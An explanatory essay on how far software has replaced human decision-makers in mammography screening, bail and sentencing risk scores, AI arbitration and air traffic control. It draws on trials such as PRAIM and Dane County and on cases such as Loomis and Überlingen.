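Some programmes have used software in place of one reader for every mammogram, instead of sorting the mammograms by risk. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, compared this arrangement with two radiologists reading the same examinations. One radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than the two radiologists, and the AI alone found 2% fewer, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Both results were non-inferior to those of the two radiologists.

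Health services already use AI in breast screening outside trials. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* lists Hungary and the Capital Region of Denmark among the places that do. In the Danish programme, reading with AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, while the reading workload fell by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%. Many Swedish regions have also begun to introduce AI-supported reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

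The effect on radiologists' jobs is smaller than one would expect from these percentages. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, calculated that replacing one of the two readers with AI for every examination would halve the readings but reduce the total workload of radiologists at the breast centres only by a low to moderate amount. This is because reading a screening examination takes 30 to 60 seconds, and the same radiologists also examine women with symptoms.

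### PRAIM and the radiologists who chose

The German study PRAIM is the main published evidence behind Vara's software. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 12 German sites screened 463,094 women, and 119 radiologists read the images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women with it. Several of the authors work for Vara, including Stefan Bunk, its chief technology officer.

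The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal so that radiologists could read them quickly. It rated 1.5% as highly suspicious, and for these it showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged the images normal. This order makes it harder for a radiologist to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the images are normal. Two radiologists still read every examination.

The study's weakness is that radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use the AI viewer. Many used it for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software could enlarge all four images at once. The group without AI therefore had a disproportionate share of the cancers. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and correct for this with statistical weights. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and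 6.0 without, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the correction. A placebo version of the analysis found almost no effect where there should have been none, which supports the correction. But weights can't adjust for unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer, and MASAI is better evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers.

In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, so about 99 in every 100 of these recalls were false alarms. The control group's radiologists found 25 cancers in a smaller set of examinations with the same tag, nearly twice the rate. These numbers are small, and the radiologists' choices may explain the gap, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds reading an examination tagged as normal.

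### What Vara's certificate allows

On 2 September 2026 Vara (2026) announced that it had received a CE certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. A medical device needs this certificate before a company can sell it in the European Union.

1. A woman attends organised screening and a radiographer takes the images as usual. The certificate does not cover women who see a doctor because of symptoms.
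2. The software analyses the images. If it classes the examination as clearly normal, it reports that result and no radiologist reads the images.
3. At least one radiologist reads every other examination.
4. A monitoring system called ATMON sets the software's threshold at each site. It then tracks changes in the mammography machines, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall.
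5. If these signals move outside fixed limits, ATMON returns the whole site to full reading by radiologists.

For the woman whose mammogram the software clears, this is full automation. People oversee the site, but nobody oversees her case.

The threshold in the fourth step largely determines both the benefit and the risk. An early feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, tested different thresholds on 2,652 examinations with an older AI system. With a low threshold, the software would have cut radiologists' reading by 17% and wrongly cleared 1% of the cancers. With a higher one, it would have cut their reading by 47% and wrongly cleared 7% of the cancers. Software has improved since then, but a programme still has to decide how many missed cancers it will accept for each hour it saves.

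The certificate lets Vara sell the product, but national guidelines still determine whether a screening programme may leave a mammogram unread by a radiologist. When PRAIM took place, a binding German guideline required two independent human readers. Vara wrote that programmes would not adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow". The rules could loosen, however. According to a German clinical guideline quoted by DocCheck, AI could take over part of the double reading with results at least as good.

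### Can monitoring stand in for a trial?

The Next Web objected that PRAIM had tested a different use of the software from the one on the certificate. Two people read every mammogram in PRAIM, whereas nobody reads the clearly normal ones under autonomous triage, so the study can't directly show what happens when radiologists don't look.

Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if every examination that the software tagged as normal had been cleared without a radiologist. Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls were 15% lower, and radiologists had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. But the researchers added this calculation afterwards, using the same data and weights. It also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations just as they did in the study. PRAIM had no figures on interval cancers when it was published, so it couldn't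 show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists had missed.

Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* describes a Spanish trial that came closer to the real arrangement, in which AI clears some mammograms without a radiologist. Researchers applied two reading strategies to the examinations of more than 30,000 women. In one, radiologists read every examination twice, as usual. In the other, AI classed low-risk examinations as normal and radiologists read the rest twice with AI support. The second strategy cut the workload by more than 60% and found over 15% more cancers, but it raised recalls by about 14%. The trial supports the general method more than it supports Vara's product.

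Vara replies that no earlier study can guarantee performance at a new site, so the assurance has to come from continuous monitoring. Good evidence supports the first claim. When researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites in the British health service, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the team had to reset the software's threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A monitoring system could catch that kind of change quickly, because a new machine or a sudden jump in the share of normal results shows up within days.

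Missed cancers are much harder to monitor. A typical PRAIM site screened roughly 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers, so a month with only nine could easily be chance. Radiologists in PRAIM found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations with a normal tag. At that rate, a typical site that left such examinations unread would miss one of these cancers about every five months. If the software missed twice as many, the site would miss two in that time, and its detection rate would barely change. These women might not learn of their cancers until symptoms appeared or the next screening found them. Monitoring can therefore show that the software still performs as it did before, but only a trial that tracks interval cancers can show that its earlier performance was good enough. The objection stands until someone runs such a trial of Vara's product or programmes have radiologists read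 a random sample of the cleared mammograms.

### What gave way, and why here

Software has replaced the second human reader in several programmes. Where national guidelines permit, it can now also read clearly normal mammograms alone. Radiologists still read everything that the software does not clear, hold the consensus conferences and decide whom to recall. Lång and colleagues noted that leaving the recall decision to radiologists also met existing legal requirements, while the legal position of AI reading alone was uncertain.

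Software may thus clear a woman on its own, but not recall her. This is a sensible way to save labour, because nearly all mammograms are normal. It also gives the software the decisions whose errors are hardest to detect. A needless recall is discovered within weeks, whereas a missed cancer may go undetected for two years.

Radiologists can also use information that is not in the images. In the safety analysis of MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were based on symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that clears mammograms without a radiologist needs another way to pick up those reports.

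Europe went further than the United States in letting algorithms replace radiologists' readings, even though American hospitals compete with one another and European screening programmes mostly don't. One reason is that American payment rules and insurance exclusions make it costly for a hospital to drop the radiologist, whereas a European public programme pays for both readings and struggles to find people to do them. The programme therefore gains from every reading it can drop, and its radiologists can move to patients who are waiting without anyone losing a job. Having two readers also made the first step less frightening, because a person still looked at every image when an algorithm replaced one reader. National cancer registers then let researchers check what happened to the women afterwards.

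Rivalry played a part, as companies wanted to be first with a certificate. Funding can also slow a public programme. In Germany, AI mammography still had no clear route to reimbursement in routine care in 2026, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Röko 2026* (2026). Vara nevertheless says that more than half of the country's screening programme runs on its software.

The shortage of radiologists that made autonomous triage attractive could also weaken its main safeguard, the return to human reading. If a site stops reading 57% of its mammograms and ATMON then returns it to full human reading, its radiologists must do 2.3 times as many readings. A programme that has let radiologists go, or not replaced those who retired, would have too few for the extra work.

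## Courts: judges who may ignore the risk score

European screening programmes can now buy software that clears a normal mammogram by itself. American criminal courts have had behaviour-prediction software for much longer. The question at a bail hearing is almost as narrow as the one in screening, namely whether the defendant will return for trial and commit no crime in the meantime, but judges still answer it themselves and may ignore the software.

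The software produces a risk score. Before a trial, the score estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. At sentencing and parole, it estimates how likely they are to reoffend. The score is an assistive tool, since nothing happens to the defendant until a judge decides.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known pretrial instruments, uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. It does not use race or gender. Court staff can find all nine facts in the records, so nobody has to interview the defendant. COMPAS, a commercial instrument from Equivant, also uses the defendant's answers to a long questionnaire, and Equivant does not publish its formula.

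Both are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, found only one instrument in use that relies on modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The PSA's weights seem to come from an ordinary statistical model, with the values rounded to whole numbers so that a clerk can add up the points by hand.

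Suppose police arrest a 23-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime), for which he got no jail sentence. He missed one court date last year. The PSA gives him points on three scales.

| What the record shows | Missing court | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 23 | not counted | 0 | not counted |
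| Present charge is not violent | not counted | not counted | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony or violent convictions | not counted | 0 | 0 |
| Missed one court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not counted |
| Missed none before that | 0 | not counted | not counted |
| Never sentenced to jail or prison | not counted | 0 | not counted |
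| Points | 4 of 7 | 5 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | no warning flag |

Each county then uses a formula to turn the three results into a recommendation. Suppose this county's formula recommends cash bail if either of the first two scores reaches 5 or the defendant is flagged for violence. The man meets none of these conditions, so the formula recommends releasing him on his promise to return. If police had arrested him a few months earlier, when he was 22, he would have received two more points for new crime. That would have raised his score to 5, and the formula would have recommended cash bail.

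The judge receives the scores and the recommendation for a hearing, where she can also listen to both sides. She might learn that the man missed his court date because he was in hospital, a reason the PSA does not take into account. She can also decide that being 22 rather than 23 does not make him a greater risk.

Setting the cut-off at 5 is a value judgement, because a lower one jails more people who would have behaved and a higher one releases more people who will misbehave.

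The scores predict only moderately well. Researchers usually measure this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. The scores therefore rank roughly three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

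### Outcomes that nobody sees

A moderately accurate risk score could still outperform a judge. To find out, researchers need to know what defendants do when released, such as whether they miss court, and they can't observe this for anyone the judge jailed. Released defendants with the same record may be a poor guide, because the judge may have jailed someone for something the record leaves out, like a threat made at the hearing. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

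Judges have more to fear from releasing a defendant than from jailing one. A released defendant who commits a violent crime may be in the newspaper the next day, but when a defendant who would have behaved perfectly spends four months in jail, no statistics record it as a mistake.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues got around most of the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They trained a machine-learning model on about 758,000 cases from New York City arrests between 2008 and 2013. Under New York law, bail judges were supposed to consider little besides whether the defendant would come back to court, so predicting that covered most of what they had to decide. The courts also assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others.

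Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Cases are assigned randomly, so their defendants are alike on average. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose behaviour they know, and let the model pick the ten riskiest to jail. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court or committed crimes than the strict judge's 80, the model chose better. This method can't show what people jailed by even the most lenient judges would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues ran the calculation under several assumptions about them.

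In these simulations the model cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities. The judges did worst with high-risk defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk defendants who faced minor charges. Strict judges jailed extra people at all levels of risk instead of focusing on the riskiest.

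The economist Ashesh Rambachan later used the same data to estimate that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, as Courthouse News reported. In his analysis, replacing judges with an algorithm where they make such mistakes improved the results, but the effect of replacing them in every case depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

These are simulations of a model that no court used. The model was stronger than the scores courts use, and the simulated decisions always followed it.

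### What judges do with a score

In 2003 Virginia gave its judges a score to identify low-risk people who could receive a milder sentence than prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but that there was no detectable improvement in public safety or the incarceration rate. This finding largely avoids the selective labels problem because it is based on what happened after real sentences.

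Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the score. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature had wanted. This estimate is weaker than the rest of their study because they had to assume that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score.

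The judges departed from the score in consistent ways. They were more lenient with young defendants, for example, although youth raises a risk score because young people reoffend more. Criminal law has long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so this leniency may reflect a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing rather than a prediction error. But judges who departed from the recommendation also gave black defendants longer sentences, which is much harder to defend.

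A judge's override can improve a decision if she knows something the software doesn't. The economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this with 62 bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. They used the random assignment of cases to estimate how many defendants would have misbehaved if each judge had followed the algorithm while releasing the same share of people. Keeping that share the same avoids treating a judge as a bad predictor just because she is more lenient. About nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have.

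The remaining tenth of judges did better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges made better use of information the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. The weaker judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicts very little. With so few judges in the better group, the findings about them are only suggestive. A hospital with this result might let only its best readers overrule the software. A court can't easily do the same, since its judges all have the same legal power.

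### The trial in Dane County

The best evidence on what a risk score changes comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, which ran the first randomised trial of one in real courtrooms. At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which means release on a promise to return. Researchers gave the judge the PSA's scores and recommendation in a random half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) analysed 1,891 cases. The percentages below come from its counts.

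| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge demanded cash when the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Judge accepted a signature when the PSA recommended it | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Defendants who got cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Defendants for whom the PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

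The score slightly changed which defendants had to pay cash bail but barely changed how many did. Even when judges saw that the PSA recommended cash bail, they released about half of those defendants on a signature. Judges' error rate was the same with and without the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted an error whenever a judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved or accepted a signature from someone who did not.

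Randomisation makes this count possible even though nobody knows how the people with cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Imagine two random groups of 1,000 defendants. In each group, judges demand cash from 250 people and release 750 on a signature. Among those 750, 150 people misbehave in the first group and 140 in the second. Both groups started with about the same number of people who would misbehave on a signature bond, whatever that number is. The judges in the second group must therefore have demanded cash from about ten more of them, and from about ten fewer people who would have behaved.

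No group in the trial had its bail set by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible error rates for it. The range was narrow enough to be useful because in about 70% of the disagreements the PSA recommended cash and the judge accepted a signature, which let the researchers see what the defendant did next. For missed court dates and for new violent crime, the PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved. A large language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse than the judge, but this is weak evidence about current models.

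The two studies tested different things, so this result need not contradict the New York one. Kleinberg and colleagues compared a powerful model with judges at the same rate of release. The Dane County comparison also depended on the county's cut-off, so the PSA may have ranked defendants sensibly and still performed worse because the cut-off was too harsh. The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had already suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless a county gives great weight to preventing missed court dates and new crimes. The trial also randomised cases, not judges. A judge who sees the PSA in every second case may start to apply its reasoning in the others, which would make its effect look smaller than it is.

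Other research also finds small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies that found modest reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

The exception is close calls. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 50%. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release. In this account, the recommendation changes decisions by reducing the blame a judge would face for a visible mistake, whether or not it gives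 the judge new information.

Automation bias, which did so much damage in mammography, hardly appears in this research. In Virginia, the score's influence on judges even declined over the years. Part of the reason may be that mammography software makes the same judgment the radiologist has to make, whereas a judge treats the score as one consideration among several.

### Why the judge stays

A model would not replace the judge just by making better predictions, because most of the reasons for having a judge have nothing to do with accuracy.

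A judge has to explain a sentence so that the defendant can challenge it and a higher court can review it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge saw a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't contest the score because the company kept its formula secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence but ruled that a judge, not a score, must decide whether someone goes to prison and for how long, and must give reasons other than the score that support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also warn judges of the instrument's weaknesses, including that the score describes groups of similar offenders and not the individual.

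The requirement to give reasons is weaker protection than it sounds, because a judge can let the score sway her and then write down other plausible reasons. People also can't reliably report their own reasoning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which judges said they weighed many factors when they set bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In another experiment, a rule with only two factors best predicted the bail decisions of 75.5% of the participants. The PSA is more open than a judge in this respect, because anyone can check its arithmetic. But a judge's written reasons give an appeal court a text that it can overturn.

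Judges also have goals besides prediction. A sentence is meant to punish in proportion to the crime and to deter others, and a forecast of reoffending can't determine how much punishment a burglary deserves. This is a strong reason to keep judges in sentencing, but a much weaker reason to keep them in bail hearings, where the decision is almost purely a prediction and the evidence against judges is strongest.

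The dispute over COMPAS adds a fairness argument for keeping judges. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. These claims can both be true, because when two groups are rearrested at different rates, no imperfect score can have equal error rates for both and also mean the same thing for each. Somebody has to choose between the two kinds of fairness, and many people want that choice made by someone who answers to the public. A legislature could make it once, when it approves the formula, so the argument supports public control of the score more than it supports having a judge in each case. Judges do not remove the unfairness either, as the longer sentences for black defendants in Virginia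 suggest.

The remaining issue is legitimacy, the sense that a decision is rightful because of who made it and how, whether or not it was accurate. Judges are elected or appointed under a constitution, and the public can hold them to account in a way it can't with a vendor. The trials described here measured errors, not legitimacy, so they can't show how much legitimacy a court would lose by automating bail. Still, many people who would accept a machine's reading of their mammogram would object to a machine sending them to prison.

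Courts face almost no pressure to automate. A defendant can't take his case to a faster court, and no court goes bankrupt because another has cheaper judges. Liability, which keeps American radiologists signing reports, plays little part because judges are immune from damages claims over their rulings. The scores have not threatened anybody's job either, since legislatures set the number of judges and the PSA does not replace the hearing.

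A government can still try to take judges out of some decisions. In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. Court staff could have released many people with low scores before they saw a judge, much as Vara's software clears normal mammograms, while judges kept the harder cases. The bail industry, which would have lost its business, forced a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law. Some civil rights groups had also opposed it because they feared that the scores were biased. Since the opponents had different motives, the vote is poor evidence that Californians insist on judges. It does show that taking even easy decisions away from judges requires a public fight that a hospital or bank would not face.

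### Arbitration, where courts have rivals

If a lack of competition protects judges from automation, private arbitration should be more automated than the courts. In arbitration, two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and the ordinary courts enforce the decision, called an award. Arbitration providers compete on price and speed.

AI has gone further in arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a leading US provider, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes. It now also takes commercial cases, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page. It handles only two-party disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses, and both sides must agree to use it.

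The AI summarises the parties' claims and evidence, and each side can correct and comment on the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, then signs and issues it. This keeps a human in the loop, but the arbitrator starts from a complete draft decision, whereas a judge with a risk score starts from a number. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the award or only signed it.

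The Association says that its early construction cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It had earlier promised larger time savings. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported a cut from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be 40% or more. The Association does not report how often arbitrators change the AI's draft, which would best show how much they still decide.

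Competitors go further. The Canadian provider ADR Chambers says that on its aiADR platform, the AI reaches the decision and a human arbitrator then confirms that its reasoning is sound before the award is issued. The company promises a fixed fee and a result in under two months (ADR Chambers, 2026). The start-up Fortuna Arbitration says its system, Arbitrus.ai, can replace human arbitrators completely. It promises to cut the average cost from $100,000 to $10,000 and to decide within 72 hours (LawNext, 2025).

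If an arbitration award is made without a human and the loser refuses to pay, the winner may not be able to collect. The winner has to ask a court to enforce the award, which in the United States happens under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. Evans (2026) concludes in *The Silicon Arbiter* that the Act as it stands does not let courts enforce awards made without a human. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement is questionable unless a person signs off. She also noted the opposite argument, that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and two companies might agree to use a machine.

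Competition has given AI a larger share of the work in arbitration, but it has not removed the human, because every provider sells a product that depends on the public courts. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026) gives a different reason for keeping the human, that human judgement "gives the process legitimacy". That may be sincere, but the Association also has a commercial reason to say it, because its awards are worthless if a judge refuses to enforce them.

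On 22 April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation, the first publicly reported annulment of this kind, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court asked whether the arbitrator had respected the procedure the parties had chosen, and found that relying on invented authorities had undermined it, according to Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

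American courts may be less strict. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that they can overturn an arbitration award only for reasons such as misconduct or bias, generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning, and might well let an award with one invented citation stand. An American customer accused an arbitrator of letting ChatGPT decide his dispute with the games company Valve, but in December 2025 a federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the accusation.

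### Rules for drafts

California has gone furthest in requiring by law that humans make the decisions. In September 2026 it enacted a bill that bars arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). The American Arbitration Association had opposed the bill. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) thought an earlier draft would have kept the Association's AI arbitrator out of California-based cases. Whether the final law does so depends on what counts as delegating. If a human reviews an AI's draft award and signs it unchanged, the Association would call that a human decision, but a losing party would probably call it delegation. Horton warned before the bill passed that a categorical ban might also conflict with the federal Act.

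California is more lenient with its own judges. An early version of the bill would have required them to disclose whether AI had helped research or draft a ruling. Legislators dropped that requirement and told the Judicial Council, which sets the rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard. Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to check AI output and consider disclosing AI use in content for the public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026).

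The Los Angeles County Superior Court is testing an AI clerk for judges, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and at least nine other states have pilots. The same analysis cites a researcher who has documented 1,641 legal decisions in cases where generative AI invented material, mostly false citations. In Europe, the AI Act's preamble states that the final decision in court must remain a human activity, but the Act's oversight duties don't apply yet.

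These AI clerks could change the judge's role more than the risk scores did. A judge who disagrees with a risk score only has to announce a different decision, as the judge in Dane County did in about half the cases in which the PSA recommended cash. Rejecting a well-written draft ruling takes more work, because the judge has to write another one with forty more cases waiting. In California, the parties may never find out that an AI had drafted a ruling.

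## Air traffic control: decisions in seconds, made by people

Unlike a judge, who can adjourn a hearing, an air traffic controller can't put off a decision for long, because an airliner at cruising height covers about 7.5 nautical miles (14 kilometres) a minute and has to keep moving to stay in the air. People still do this work all over the world, although it looks like something machines should have taken over decades ago, since the rules for keeping aircraft apart are exact and the aircraft's positions are already in a computer.

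### Keeping aircraft apart and planning the flow

A controller's main task is separation, which at cruising height means keeping aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. She is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, and tells pilots by radio to climb, descend, turn or change speed.

Two airliners flying straight at each other at the same height, 30 nautical miles apart, close at 15 miles a minute. They will break the 5-mile separation limit in 100 seconds and meet in two minutes. A good controller will have noticed the pair ten minutes earlier and told one of them to climb 1,000 feet. She therefore makes most decisions calmly, but she may have a dozen other aircraft to watch, and if she overlooks a pair she has very little time to correct the mistake.

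In flow management, traffic managers decide hours ahead how many aircraft may enter a sector or land at an airport. They hold flights on the ground or send them around storms. A mistake here usually delays passengers. Traffic managers also limit each sector to the number of aircraft that a human controller can handle, so some delays result from relying on human controllers.

### Warnings, and one machine that gives orders

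Software already helps at every stage, but it gives orders only in the last half-minute.

| Time before a possible collision | What the software does | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Predicts which sectors will be too crowded | Traffic managers |
| Up to about 20 minutes | Compares planned routes and lists likely conflicts | Controller |
| About 2 minutes or less | Flashes a conflict alert on the radar screen | Controller |
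| 20 to 48 seconds | Warns pilots in the cockpit of nearby traffic | Pilots look for the other aircraft |
| 15 to 35 seconds | Orders pilots to climb or descend | Pilots must obey |

The last two rows describe TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which large airliners must carry. It works without help from the ground. Each unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates how soon they will be closest, and coordinates with the other aircraft's unit so that one climbs while the other descends. The designers allowed the pilot about five seconds to react.

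TCAS gives no orders close to the ground, where an order to descend could be fatal, so at that height only a person can give one. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. A conflict alert had sounded in the tower, and TCAS had warned the airline pilots of traffic about 20 seconds before the impact. The controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it.

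### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich. One controller was watching two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar, and the telephone lines were down, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him.

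| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported that it was descending on TCAS orders, but the controller missed the message |
| 0 | The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died |

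The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's order and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The TCAS orders would have worked if both crews had obeyed them, and the controller's order would probably have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. The controller could not see on his screen what TCAS had ordered.

The international rules at the time did not make clear whether a pilot should obey TCAS or the controller. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in 2001 after the same kind of contradiction. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them the opposite, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to manoeuvre until the danger is over.

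Pilots must follow TCAS over a controller because two aircraft on a collision course must take their instructions from the same source. TCAS can instruct both at once, whereas a controller has to speak to one crew after the other. The rule doesn't depend on TCAS having better judgement. The pilot still moves the controls but has almost nothing to decide under the rules, and on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre.

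People still took the blame for Überlingen. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

### The Advanced Automation System

The United States once planned to automate the job of keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. In August 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking controllers. A few months later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs and regulates American air traffic control, published a plan to rebuild the whole system, partly so that fewer controllers could handle more traffic. Software would first find conflicts between aircraft, then suggest solutions, and eventually send instructions to aircraft by itself.

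All this needed new computers and workstations, which the FAA called the Advanced Automation System. IBM won the main contract in 1988. By 1994 the estimated cost had risen from about $2.5 billion to around $7 billion, and the project was years late. The FAA cancelled large parts of it that June and cut back the rest. Government auditors later estimated that about $1.5 billion had been wasted.

The FAA kept changing its requirements, and both the agency and IBM underestimated how hard the software would be to write. The reliability target was also extreme, at about three seconds of downtime a year, and engineers had to meet it while replacing the old system with thousands of aircraft in the air. The project's failure is good evidence that large safety-critical software is hard to build. It is not much evidence that computers can't separate aircraft, because the project collapsed before automatic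 separation, the ambitious part, got a serious trial.

The FAA then bought smaller pieces, including new displays and the tool that lists likely conflicts 20 minutes ahead. NASA engineers kept working on automatic separation. In the early 2000s they proposed that a ground computer send conflict-free routes straight to the cockpit, with a second, independent program as a safety net. They tested the idea in simulators, but the FAA never adopted it for live traffic.

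### SMART

The FAA's largest current AI project, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), manages traffic flow rather than the separation between aircraft. Palantir, Thales and a smaller company, Air Space Intelligence, competed to build it, according to The Air Current. On 22 June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth $875 million (Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026)). The contract also covers a new data system for the FAA's national command centre, on which SMART runs (FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026)).

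SMART started on 21 September 2026 with the three main airports around Washington. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) describes how several people handle a recommendation in turn.

1. The software predicts where traffic will exceed capacity and finds flights that could take another route or time.
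2. FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
3. The command centre forwards them to the facilities that control the airspace concerned.
4. Local managers decide whether to act on them.

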